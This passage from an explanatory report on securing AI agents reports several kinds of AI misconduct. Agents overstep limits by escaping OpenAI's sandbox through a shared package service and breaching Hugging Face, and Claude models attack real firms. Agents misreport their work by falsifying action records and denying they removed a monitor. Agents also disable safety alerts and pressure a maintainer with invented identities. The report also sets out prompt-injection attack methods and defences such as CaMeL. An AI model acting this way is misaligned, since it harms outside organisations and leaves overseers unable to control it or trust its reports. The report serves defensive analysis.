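A detector of planted instructions also assumes that the attack looks like an instruction. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test of auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. An outside firm commissioned by Anthropic ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. By the rule of three, this supports a failure rate below about 4% for scenarios of the kind the firm chose. The researcher Johann Rehberger then reported success rates of roughly 60 to 80% on a small sample with a different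 kind of attack, in which web content contained no harmful instruction but led the agent to run his code through its own routine steps.

### Injection rates measured in 2026

The July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports three tests with attackers who could refine their attacks. The results below are for the model with extended reasoning on.

| Task | Attacker | Without extra safeguards | With safeguards |
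|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Automated, developed on the same scenarios against earlier models, 200 attempts at each | 0.56% of attempts, 13 of 40 scenarios | 0.18%, 4 of 40 (probes) |
| Operating a computer through its screen | Automated, developed directly on the test scenarios, 200 attempts at each | 0.54%, 1 of 14 | 0.25%, 1 of 14 (probes) |
| Browsing the web | Attacks by professional red-teamers, 10 attempts at each scenario | 3.70%, 11 of 129 | 0%, 0 of 129 (auto mode) |

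Anthropic calls this a deliberately permissive threat model. Real attackers rarely know exactly how the target is set up, and each further attempt adds to their risk of being caught. But if they can keep trying, the number of scenarios in which they eventually succeed matters more than the share of attempts that succeed. In the coding test, fewer than one attempt in a hundred succeeded, but an attacker who kept trying got through in almost a third of the scenarios.

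The zero in the last row, which led to The Decoder's headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, applies only with auto mode on. Even if the 129 scenarios were an independent random sample of the attacks users face, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%.

To compare models across companies, Anthropic used a benchmark that the security firm Gray Swan built with AISI, its American counterpart and several developers. It contains 1,130 attacks from a public competition, selected because they worked on several models. The attacker uses these known attacks without adapting them to the model. Within 15 attempts, the attacker succeeds 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. For a single attempt, the rates are 0.2% for Opus 5 and 3.1% for Sol.

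Anthropic ran this comparison itself, testing its own models without additional safeguards and its rivals' through public services that may have included some. The test conditions therefore probably didn't favour Claude in that respect. If the attempts had been independent, with a 3.1% chance of success each, at least one in fifteen would have succeeded about 38% of the time. That is almost twice the measured rate, which suggests that success depends a good deal on the scenario.

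Results for one task are a poor guide to results for another. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attacks in a restricted coding environment. When it worked through a graphical interface, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. Over 200 attempts, at least one succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them.

Some published figures for "prompt injection" seem to measure a different threat. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* gives success rates between 7.89% and 88.30% for attacks that continue over several turns of conversation. The techniques include role-play and rewording a request after a refusal, which a hostile user can do. Someone who emails Maria normally gets no reply from her assistant, so he can't argue with it. An operator worried about planted text shouldn't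 compare these rates with Gray Swan's.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) accepts that some injections will succeed and limits what they can do. Until developers can reliably detect injections, Meta advises, an agent that works without supervision should have at most two of these three properties in any one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
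- **C:** it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

Maria's assistant has all three. Removing any one breaks the path from the attacker's email to the budget and back to the attacker, but each choice costs her something different:

| Property removed | What the assistant may still do | What Maria loses |
|---|---|---|
| A | Read mail from trusted senders only | Summaries of mail from new customers |
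| B | Read and send mail in an environment with no private data | Most of the reason for having it |
| C | Send to trusted recipients only, or after she has checked the draft | Speed, and unsupervised replies to strangers |

An agent can sometimes change configurations during a task. For instance, it may search the web first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

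Ordinary software can enforce these limits, so they hold however persuasive the planted text is. But they work only if the permissions are correct and somebody has identified every way data can leave. In Meta's example, a travel assistant is not allowed to visit web addresses it has constructed itself, because an address can carry private data to whoever runs the site. A list of trusted senders also fails if an attacker takes over a colleague's account.

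Meta states that the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes, or less serious results of injection such as a false statement in its answer. The last exclusion matters for Maria because an assistant that can't send anything may still falsely tell her that a supplier has new bank details, and she may then make the payment herself.

### CaMeL: separating the plan from the data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, lets an agent keep all three properties but controls how data moves between them. Suppose Maria asks her assistant to find Bob's address in her last email and remind him of tomorrow's meeting. Willison uses a request like this to explain the steps:

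1. A planning model reads only Maria's request. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts Bob's address and sends him the reminder.
2. An interpreter, the program that carries out this plan, fetches the email. It attaches labels that record where the text came from and who may read it. The planning model never sees the text.
3. A quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. It has no tools, so it can't send or open anything, whatever the email tells it to do.
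4. The interpreter labels the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks a policy, such as "send only to trusted recipients". If the address is on Maria's list, the message goes out. If it isn't, the interpreter can ask her.

An instruction to forward the budget now has no effect, because the plan contains no such step and the email can't add one. The attacker can still try to make the quarantined model return his address in place of Bob's. Willison proposed the two separate models in 2023, but his design had no labels and didn't prevent this substitution. CaMeL's policy check prevents it if the policy is correct.

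#### Results with and without CaMeL

The first tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary user tasks and 35 attacker goals in areas such as banking and travel. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminated nearly all the attacks while agents completed a comparable share of the tasks.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, adapted AgentDojo to systems in which one agent delegates work to several others. They ran 949 attack cases per model in each configuration, with these success rates:

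| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL extended across agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so this test can't show what CaMeL adds for that model. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating this result as general immunity, since large adaptive tests have found successful attacks on every frontier model they covered. The argument from CaMeL's design is better evidence for it because that argument doesn't depend on which attacks the testers chose.

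CaMeL can reduce an agent's usefulness much more than the first tests suggested. On a separate benchmark of professional tasks, adding it to each agent lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. This is partly because the planning model has to write its program before it sees any of the data.

#### How the guarantee fails between agents

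The few attacks that succeeded when each agent used CaMeL all exploited the handover from one agent to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues also demonstrated this with three agents. A user asked the coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. One agent fetched the applications from a database, which contained a planted instruction. The coordinator then put the summary into its request to the agent that sends messages.

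That agent's planning model is supposed to read only trusted requests. It treated the coordinator's message as one and planned an extra email to the attacker. Each agent had kept untrusted data away from its own plan, as CaMeL requires, but text that was data for one agent had become an instruction for the next. The failure resembles Lowe's attack on the Needham–Schroeder protocol, where Alice and Bob both followed the rules and Bob was still deceived.

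The repair gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on what a tool returned, and the labels stay attached to the data as it moves. This extension reduced the share of tasks completed in the professional benchmark by another 3.2 percentage points on average.

#### What CaMeL leaves out

Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL does not fully solve prompt injection. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL's threat model treats the user's prompt and the output of some tools as trusted. If Maria copies an attacker's text into her request, the planning model will base its plan on that text. Users also have to write the policies and keep them up to date, and a policy that lists the wrong recipient as trusted allows the data to be sent to them.

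The policies check one action at a time, so they can't naturally express a requirement about the whole task, such as that the agent must eventually close every incident ticket it opens. Nikolaou and colleagues also check the complete plan before it runs, which can catch violations of such requirements but may reject safe plans too.

Some useful tasks don't fit the design. If Maria asks her assistant to do whatever her manager's latest email says, the planning model can't write a plan, because the steps are in an email it isn't allowed to read. *Capability-Based Data Flow Enforcement Against Prompt Injection* describes this problem and adds that recognising a phishing email remains the user's job. CaMeL keeps an email from taking control of the assistant, but it doesn't guarantee that what the email says is true.

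### Human approval

The Rule of Two and CaMeL both leave some decisions to a person. *Input threats*, a guide from the non-profit software security group OWASP, also recommends human approval before irreversible steps. Such approval can stop attacks nobody foresaw, because Maria knows whether she wanted to send the budget to anyone.

This depends on an attentive approver who can see what she is approving. Suppose the assistant asks Maria to confirm 40 actions a day and one in 10,000 comes from an attacker. In a working year of 250 days, she will see about one malicious request among thousands of harmless ones. Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning blindly. Willison fears the same and gives the example of Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing email when he was jet-lagged.

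Maria is more likely to read confirmation requests carefully if she gets fewer of them. If the agent needed her approval only for unknown recipients, it might interrupt her twice a week, and she would then have time to check the address. The confirmation should also show the actual file and recipient, taken from the action itself. If it shows the agent's own description of the action, an attack that has misled the agent may mislead Maria too.

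Human approval takes time, and it rules out agents that work overnight or make thousands of changes an hour, so operators have a strong incentive to drop it. Since mid-August 2026, Claude Code has by default used auto mode's automatic check instead of asking for permission. This may be safer for users who used to click "yes" every time, but it relies on a classifier's estimate of what the user wanted instead of the user's own knowledge.

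### Lowering the rate or limiting the damage

Ranking and detectors lower the rate at which injections succeed. They leave the agent's abilities largely intact, and their drawbacks for users are mainly false alarms and some extra computing. However, even a low success rate can add up to a high risk over many attempts. If an assistant receives 1,000 planted instructions a year and has an independent 0.2% chance of following each one, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 86%. Making the model ten times more resistant reduces that to about 18%, which is a large gain but still too much risk if one success exposes every file in the company.

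The Rule of Two and CaMeL limit what a successful injection can do. An assistant that can't send anything to unknown addresses can't email the budget to one, however many planted instructions it reads. These limits also prevent some legitimate uses. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* states that its patterns stop agents from solving arbitrary tasks, and describes this as a good trade-off. Human approval can lower the rate of successful injections if Maria reads every request carefully, and it can limit the damage if the agent can't take the most harmful actions without her.

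Willison is dismissive of measures that only lower the rate of successful attacks, because an attacker will look for the 1% that a 99% detector misses. He is right where a single success is disastrous. But limiting what an agent can send does not prevent false summaries, so reducing how often they occur is still worthwhile. Companies also combine the two kinds of measure. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft marks untrusted text and runs detectors, and has also developed FIDES, which controls the flow of information using an approach similar to CaMeL's.

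Maria could reasonably let the assistant read and summarise all her mail with a detector in place and reply freely to people she already writes to, but require it to ask her before sending a file to anyone else. An attacker who took over a colleague's account could still get the budget sent to that account, so the assistant should need her approval to send the most sensitive files, whoever the recipient is.

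## When the AI agent itself crosses the boundary

The attacker who emails Maria needs her assistant to mistake his words for hers, but an agent can also do damage when nobody has attacked it. Suppose Maria asks her assistant to finish a report that requires a file from a folder it isn't allowed to open. A sensible employee would tell her. An agent whose training rewarded it for finishing tasks may instead look for a password in her old mail, or for a flaw in the program that controls access to the folder.

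Most of the safeguards described so far assume an attacker who has to get in from outside, but the agent is already inside. It has the valid credentials it needs to do its job, so access checks let it through. It can work for days and look for flaws in everything it can reach, including parts of the system that nobody thought of as a way out. Thousands of copies may run at once, so one may well find a way out that any single copy would probably miss. If the copies can exchange messages, that one can tell the rest.

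The obvious safeguard is a sandbox. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped theirs and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

### What OpenAI's sandbox was meant to stop

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. In its August 2026 technical report on the incident, OpenAI says it ran the test without the classifiers that normally block hacking because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. Two models took part in the break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The research model did most of the damage.

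Each agent worked in its own container, a kind of sandbox, without direct access to the internet. It fetched software packages through Artifactory, a commercial program that OpenAI ran on its own network. For some tasks, agents could also reach web pages through a centrally controlled cache.

OpenAI says these limits addressed three risks: uncontrolled outbound connections, visits to prohibited destinations, and poor visibility into what a model did on the network. The limits balanced security against usefulness based on OpenAI's "understanding of the threat at the time". OpenAI doesn't spell out that understanding, but the design suggests it assumed, among other things, that agents would use Artifactory to install packages and would not turn it into a route to the internet.

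### From a note in May to a break-in in July

On 8 May, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it depended on files the agent couldn't reach. The agent tried to get to the internet through Artifactory, failed, and left a file behind. Four days later, another agent that lacked a file left a note in Artifactory asking for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the notes became a message board. The agents could do this without exploiting a security flaw because OpenAI had given them all the same credential. On 26 May, agents exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, partly by using information from the board. Around that time, an internal team noticed the board and some forbidden internet access.

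A month later, on 26 June, the agents used the shared credential and a previously unknown flaw to make themselves administrators of Artifactory. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged scans of the internal network. Responders traced the scans to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using Artifactory to leave each other messages and to reach other machines. The staff on call advised that the run didn't have to stop. The activity continued for another week, until it caused an Artifactory outage late on 4 July.

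This time, responders discovered that agents had taken over Artifactory. Over 5 and 6 July, OpenAI replaced it with a fresh installation, removed the shared credential from new work, blocked the vulnerable paths and reported the flaw to the software's maker. But the leaders responsible for incidents had not yet understood what the message board meant, and the cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

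Shortly after midnight on 8 July, agents were on the public internet again. Later that day, they built a new message board by creating folders whose names were the messages. On 10 July, one of them found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them for the others. From 11 to 13 July, agents used exposed credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of the workers that process its datasets and to download four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one worker to having administrative access across several clusters of machines.

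OpenAI noticed none of this as it happened. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered a security incident, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July because agents were attacking its own research infrastructure. On 20 July, its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and connected the agents to the Hugging Face incident.

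### One service and one credential

On paper, several safeguards stood between an agent and the internet:

| Safeguard | Purpose | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Container and virtual machine | Keep the agent away from the machine it runs on | Two agents gained full control of the virtual machine on 9 July |
| Outbound network rules | Block direct internet access | They stopped a direct attempt on 9 July, and the agent then went through Artifactory |
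| Separate environments | Keep agents apart | Agents exchanged messages through Artifactory |
| Credential for Artifactory | Let agents install packages | Agents shared it and used it to become administrators |
| Monitoring | Alert staff | It raised alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, but none about the break-in at Hugging Face |

The outbound rules blocked the agent when it tried to connect directly, but they had to allow traffic to Artifactory, which could fetch things from outside on the agent's behalf. Similarly, the dry generators at Fukushima were useless once the switchgear they depended on had flooded. An engineer who tested only the outbound rules would have found that they worked.

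Removing the shared credential, another common cause, helped to close the route by which agents had become administrators in June. It didn't prevent a new message board, because the other shared weakness remained. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, explain that an agent could create folders with only the permissions it needed to install packages, and that Artifactory does not keep its users' activity apart.

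A shared service can also let a failure in one week lead to another the next. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys and attack code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's cache, and used them to become administrators again. The alarm went off at 12:03, and responders began to stop the runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report that the agents used these credentials, but it might have lost the layer that had raised the alarm if responders had taken longer.

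### OpenAI's lessons and an outside check

The agents were under strong pressure to cheat. No model has solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and some of those may be impossible. These tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of those that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI also discovered that training had sometimes rewarded agents for departing from the intended method. In one exercise, an agent had to give a post a particular time, but its interface offered no way to set one. It searched its environment, took control of the machine and changed the time, and training rewarded it for succeeding.

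OpenAI concludes that no single control is fully reliable and that each security goal needs several independent controls for prevention, detection and mitigation. It has removed Artifactory from the research environment where the agents worked. High-risk code must now run inside virtual machines, behind separate layers of network isolation at the sandbox and in the surrounding infrastructure. OpenAI is also adding tripwires and developing tools that use its own models to test the environment regularly.

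Perhaps the most useful change is that staff should now pause an activity by default if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is false. On 27 June, staff let a suspicious run continue because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI has also expanded its monitoring of the reasoning that models write down as they work. It says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI made that judgement in hindsight, and the alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it, which did not happen on 27 June.

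OpenAI makes a similar claim for the guardrails around its commercial products. Its classifiers would have flagged the hacking, but hacking was the assigned task, so they would have blocked the test along with the break-in. Auto-review, in which another model checks risky actions before they run, looks more useful. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI examined. A check like this could also operate during tests if it allowed agents to attack their assigned target and blocked attacks on anything else.

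OpenAI also tested the instructions and software that surround its commercial coding agent, and found that they cut the tendency to attack systems outside the task to less than 1% of its previous level. Wijk and colleagues count about 700 agents in the attack on Hugging Face. If the same reduction had applied there, up to seven would still have taken part, and a single agent was enough to post working credentials for the rest. The results support claims about customers' agents, but they provide little evidence about a research environment where the same guardrails are off, so OpenAI needs a separate record of the safeguards in each setting.

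#### What the outside investigators found

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for the AI safety group Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Their findings support OpenAI's outline of events from 7 July onwards and confirm that Artifactory was the agents' main channel.

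However, they saw only one transcript from before the repairs, so what they say about the signs in May and the decision of 27 June relies on OpenAI's own account. Their agreement with OpenAI also did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or what changes it planned. They still think classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

The two reports differ on the agents' goal. OpenAI says they looked for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out early how to generate the answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI's automatic scorer worked, because they wrongly expected it to check how they had obtained those answers.

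A disagreement about records matters more for monitoring. OpenAI says it observed attempts to falsify records of agents' actions, but that none affected the logs its graders or monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found falsified actions in at least 96 (about 7%) of the transcripts OpenAI gave them. These were small experiments, and the agents' preparations remained visible. The two statements may concern different logs, but a monitor that reads only the recorded actions can't be relied on without checking that the record is true.

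The agents made no comparable effort to hide their reasoning, and seem not to have expected the scorer to read it. That helps OpenAI's new monitoring, but agents may not keep behaving this way. Wijk and colleagues also had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and could not rule out that it misled them.

Luck may have limited the damage. At around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues don't know why. They suspect an outside process killed the agents, but nobody at OpenAI had yet connected them with an attack on Hugging Face.

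### Anthropic's open path to the internet

After OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In six of them, Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incidents happened in April.

In all six runs, Claude was supposed to find a hidden piece of data in a simulated network from Irregular, an outside firm that helps run such tests. According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, it did have access, so it didn't need to break out of anything.

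Three models were involved:

| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company whose domain matched the fictional target's name, and reached several hundred rows of data | Recognised that the system was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran | Considered the possibility, then decided that it was in a simulation |
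| An internal research model (one run) | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. But that average covers many different tests, and all the break-ins came from tests involving one partner's environment, so an operator can learn little from it about the risk once a path to the internet is open. Even the statement that there was no internet access made matters worse, because it gave Claude a reason to treat every real system it found as part of the exercise.

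Anthropic says several layers of defence could have prevented the break-ins or made them less likely: the companies could have checked every path to the internet before the tests, watched the logs during them and read the transcripts more thoroughly afterwards. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions either. An agent can harm people from inside a test range, even though, as Anthropic says, a range containing only fictional companies may look low-risk because nothing inside it is real.

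Anthropic calls these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and contrasts them with OpenAI's, where agents exploited an unknown flaw to escape. The contrast is fair with regard to how the agents crossed the boundary, but it is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued in all four runs after recognising that the company was real. In two of those runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

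### A new threat or a badly built sandbox?

OpenAI attributes the July incident to a change in the threat. It calls the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation, and advises organisations to stop assuming that sophisticated attacks need constant human direction. There is good evidence for this. The agents found several previously unknown flaws, shared their discoveries and divided the work, and some risked failing their own task to gather information for the others. Wijk and colleagues think that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved as much alone. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers say that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

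Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that critics of the industry blame the companies, arguing that many such events result from lapses in security. OpenAI itself lists limiting access to what a task needs and keeping systems separate among the long-established security basics. Giving many agents one credential for a service that doesn't separate its users violates both. The flaw that let agents take over a host machine on 19 July was also already public.

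OpenAI's stated purpose for the network limits also counts against it, because they were meant to prevent uncontrolled outbound connections and failed to do so. OpenAI could answer that the limits were never meant to withstand agents that discover new flaws. But its statement about how the threat was understood at the time comes from a report written after the failure. Under the test applied earlier to the British banks, an exclusion counts only if it was recorded beforehand.

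#### How quickly the assumption aged

In container escape tests published in March 2026, agents exploited only known flaws. By 26 June, agents at OpenAI were using a previously unknown one. After about three months, the tests no longer supported designing a sandbox on the assumption that it would hold if all known flaws were fixed.

Such an assumption can become false when the model becomes more capable, but also when more copies run or they have more time. Both make it more likely that one of them finds a flaw. OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer could be more likely to join the message board. A sandbox that held in one test may therefore fail in the next, even if the model and the sandbox stay the same, because the next test runs more copies or gives them more time.

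The change in the threat is a reasonable excuse for the first surprise, but a poor one for the break-in at Hugging Face. By the end of May, a team at OpenAI had seen agents communicating through Artifactory and reaching the internet. By 5 July, responders knew that agents had taken over Artifactory. Yet when the tests resumed two days later, OpenAI connected the agents to a new installation of Artifactory. Part of the reason was that the leaders had not received the responders' findings in a form that made their importance clear.

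The incident can't show whether better controls will be enough against more capable agents, because the sandbox lacked some ordinary controls. Closing the open path would have prevented the break-ins through Anthropic's tests, whatever the models could discover. At OpenAI, separating the agents properly and stopping the run on 27 June would at least have made the attack much harder. A future agent may defeat even a well-built sandbox, and then only a layer outside the sandbox can help.

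### Safeguards within the agent's reach

OpenAI's plans rely heavily on monitoring, which two of its agents interfered with in October. According to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*, OpenAI had told one agent not to send messages on the workplace chat app. On 3 October, the agent took this as permission to switch off safety alerts meant for the security team. Three days later, another agent removed its own monitor while copying code, then told the programmer it had not. OpenAI doesn't know whether the models were overzealous or tend to evade monitoring. In either case, a monitor is safer where the agent has no permission to change it.

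An agent can also target the people whose approval serves as a safeguard. During tests by AISI in the summer of 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malware into a code repository whose human maintainer had to approve the change. The Associated Press reports that it invented identities to pressure the maintainer. In its review, Anthropic found it very difficult to turn the model away from the attack, even after telling it that it was dealing with real people.

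Giving agents a copy of their target doesn't contain them if they can still reach the original. In October, the research company Trajectory Labs asked agents for the official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist and told them never to give up. andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026), a second-hand account in Russian, says about 40 of the agents probed the live website of Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark in question. When researchers moved the experiment to a local copy, some agents found the real server's address and returned to it. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this. If the account is right, the failure is hard to attribute to a new threat, because the July incident had already shown what persistent agents may do with an impossible task and a route to the internet.

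A ranking of models by their most dangerous abilities doesn't cover harms that require hardly any ability. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, which marked the tip as spam. According to the Associated Press, Anthropic had asked the model to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. Anthropic had kept this model under lighter protections against misuse because it could give little help with weapons, but it needed only a web form to send the police a false tip.

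A safeguard against one threat may contribute to another. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes OpenAI's 18 November disclosure about an agent whose context had been reset. The agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training models to resist prompt injection. If so, a layer meant to protect users like Maria from strangers' emails made the agent less trustworthy.

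### Do alignment methods fail under the same conditions?

When an agent can reach its safeguards, much depends on whether it tries to disable them. Alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developers intend, is then itself a layer of defence. In July, this layer failed in hundreds of agents at once. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board quickly joined the attack, although agents recognised that it was outside their task. Nearly all the agents involved were copies of just two models, so they shared whatever flaws their training had left, and another copy of the same model would have been a poor choice to guard them.

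A developer can combine several alignment methods, but this helps only if they fail under different conditions. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven:

- **Human feedback:** people rate a model's answers, and training favours the kinds they prefer.
- **AI feedback:** another model gives the ratings, following written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong training:** a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model.
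- **Debate:** two models argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- **Representation engineering:** researchers find and alter a model's internal patterns for concepts such as honesty. Circuit-breaking, described earlier, belongs here.
- **Iterated amplification:** a person divides hard tasks among weaker AI systems, and a stronger system learns from the result.
- **Scientist AI:** developers build a system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals.

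Dung and Mai then asked which of these methods might fail under each of seven conditions:

| Condition | Methods that may fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Safety costs more than developers will pay | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI | Debate |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early to fake good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, representation engineering | None |
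| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, debate | Scientist AI |
| Further training on a narrow bad task causes broad misbehaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, debate | None |
| Judging an answer is hardly easier than producing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, debate | None |
| Lessons from alignment training carry over to new situations in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | None |

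Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are the easiest methods to add to today's models, but they share nearly all their weaknesses, so a developer who uses all three may get little more protection than from one. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, since only the last condition in the table threatens both. But Dung and Mai note that nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice, and that Scientist AI and iterated amplification, which avoid many of the shared weaknesses, would probably be too costly for companies that fear falling behind.

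Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. It rests on argument and published findings rather than new experiments, and some of its entries are uncertain. For example, their table lists iterated amplification as not prone to faked good behaviour or collusion, but their text says it may be prone to both. A developer can use the table to decide where to look for joint failures, but would still need to measure how often two methods fail in the same case, because a shared failure condition doesn't show that.

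The July incident is an example of the condition that threatens six of the seven methods. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool. It believes they carried this habit over to improvised channels, where they contacted agents that were supposed to be working alone. Serious cases of such contact became much more frequent during one of the training runs behind the research model. OpenAI measured the increase only after the attack, when it reviewed the models' reasoning.

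## How an operator maps safeguards to attackers and scenarios

Dung and Mai's table pairs alignment methods with the conditions under which they may fail. A company that runs an AI system can draw up a similar table, called a coverage matrix, for everything that protects the system. Each row is a scenario and each column is a safeguard. The cells record whether the safeguard should stop that scenario, and on what evidence. The work goes roughly like this:

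1. List the assets, meaning whatever an attacker could take or a fault could damage.
2. List the attackers, with their goals, knowledge, access and resources, and the faults that need no attacker.
3. Write at least one concrete scenario for each.
4. Mark every safeguard in every scenario as designed for it, possibly helpful or irrelevant.
5. Wherever a safeguard counts as designed for the scenario, record the assumption behind it, the evidence, the date of the last test and the person responsible.
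6. Look for rows in which no safeguard was designed for the scenario, and for components that several safeguards share.
7. Decide whether to close each gap or accept the risk, and write the decision down.

"Possibly helpful" is for safeguards that may work outside their scope but haven't been tested there. They are worth having, but a row with nothing better still counts as empty.

### A firm whose agent pays refunds

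Suppose a firm called Larch sells furniture online and rents a language model to run its support agent. The agent answers customers by chat and email, issues refunds, and reads customer files, which contain addresses, orders and past correspondence. Larch mainly wants to protect its money and its customers' data. It doesn't hold the model's weights, so RAND's security levels apply to its supplier instead.

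Larch starts with five scenarios:

- **Abusive user:** a logged-in customer talks the agent into showing him somebody else's file.
- **Planted instructions:** a stranger emails a document about another customer's order, and text inside it tells the agent to send him her file.
- **Dishonest employee:** a supervisor gets a friend to buy a sofa, then approves a refund while the friend keeps the sofa.
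- **Agent exceeding its task:** the agent, told to close every complaint by the evening, looks for a way to raise its own refund limit.
- **Honest error:** the agent confuses two of a customer's orders and refunds the wrong one.

It has six safeguards:

- **Filter:** a classifier checks messages and documents for attempts to manipulate the agent.
- **File access:** the database opens only the file of the customer who is logged in, or whose order number an email or chat message quotes.
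- **Refund rules:** the payment program pays only to the card used for the purchase, never more than the price, and requires approval above £100.
- **Approval:** a supervisor decides on those larger refunds.
- **Sandbox:** the agent's environment can reach only the database, the payment program and the mail program.
- **Monitor:** a program records what the agent opens and pays, and alerts the supervisors to unusual patterns.

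For the service that customers use, the matrix looks like this:

| Scenario | Filter | File access | Refund rules | Approval | Sandbox | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive user | Designed | Designed | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Possible |
| Planted instructions | Designed | Possible | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Possible | Possible |
| Dishonest employee | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Possible | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Possible |
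| Agent exceeding its task | Irrelevant | Possible | Designed | Possible | Designed | Designed |
| Honest error | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Possible | Designed | Irrelevant | Possible |

Larch's table lists no safeguard against the dishonest employee. The first draft listed two, approval and the monitor, because a person checks large refunds and a program reports odd ones. The firm removed both after filling in their assumptions. Approval works only if the supervisor is honest, and the monitor sends its alerts to the supervisors, so a supervisor who approves a friend's refund can also dismiss the alert about it.

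Planted instructions are also a weak point, since the filter is the only safeguard designed for them. Restricting file access limits the leak to one customer but doesn't prevent it, because the stranger's email quotes a real order number and the database opens the file he wants.

#### What stands behind an entry

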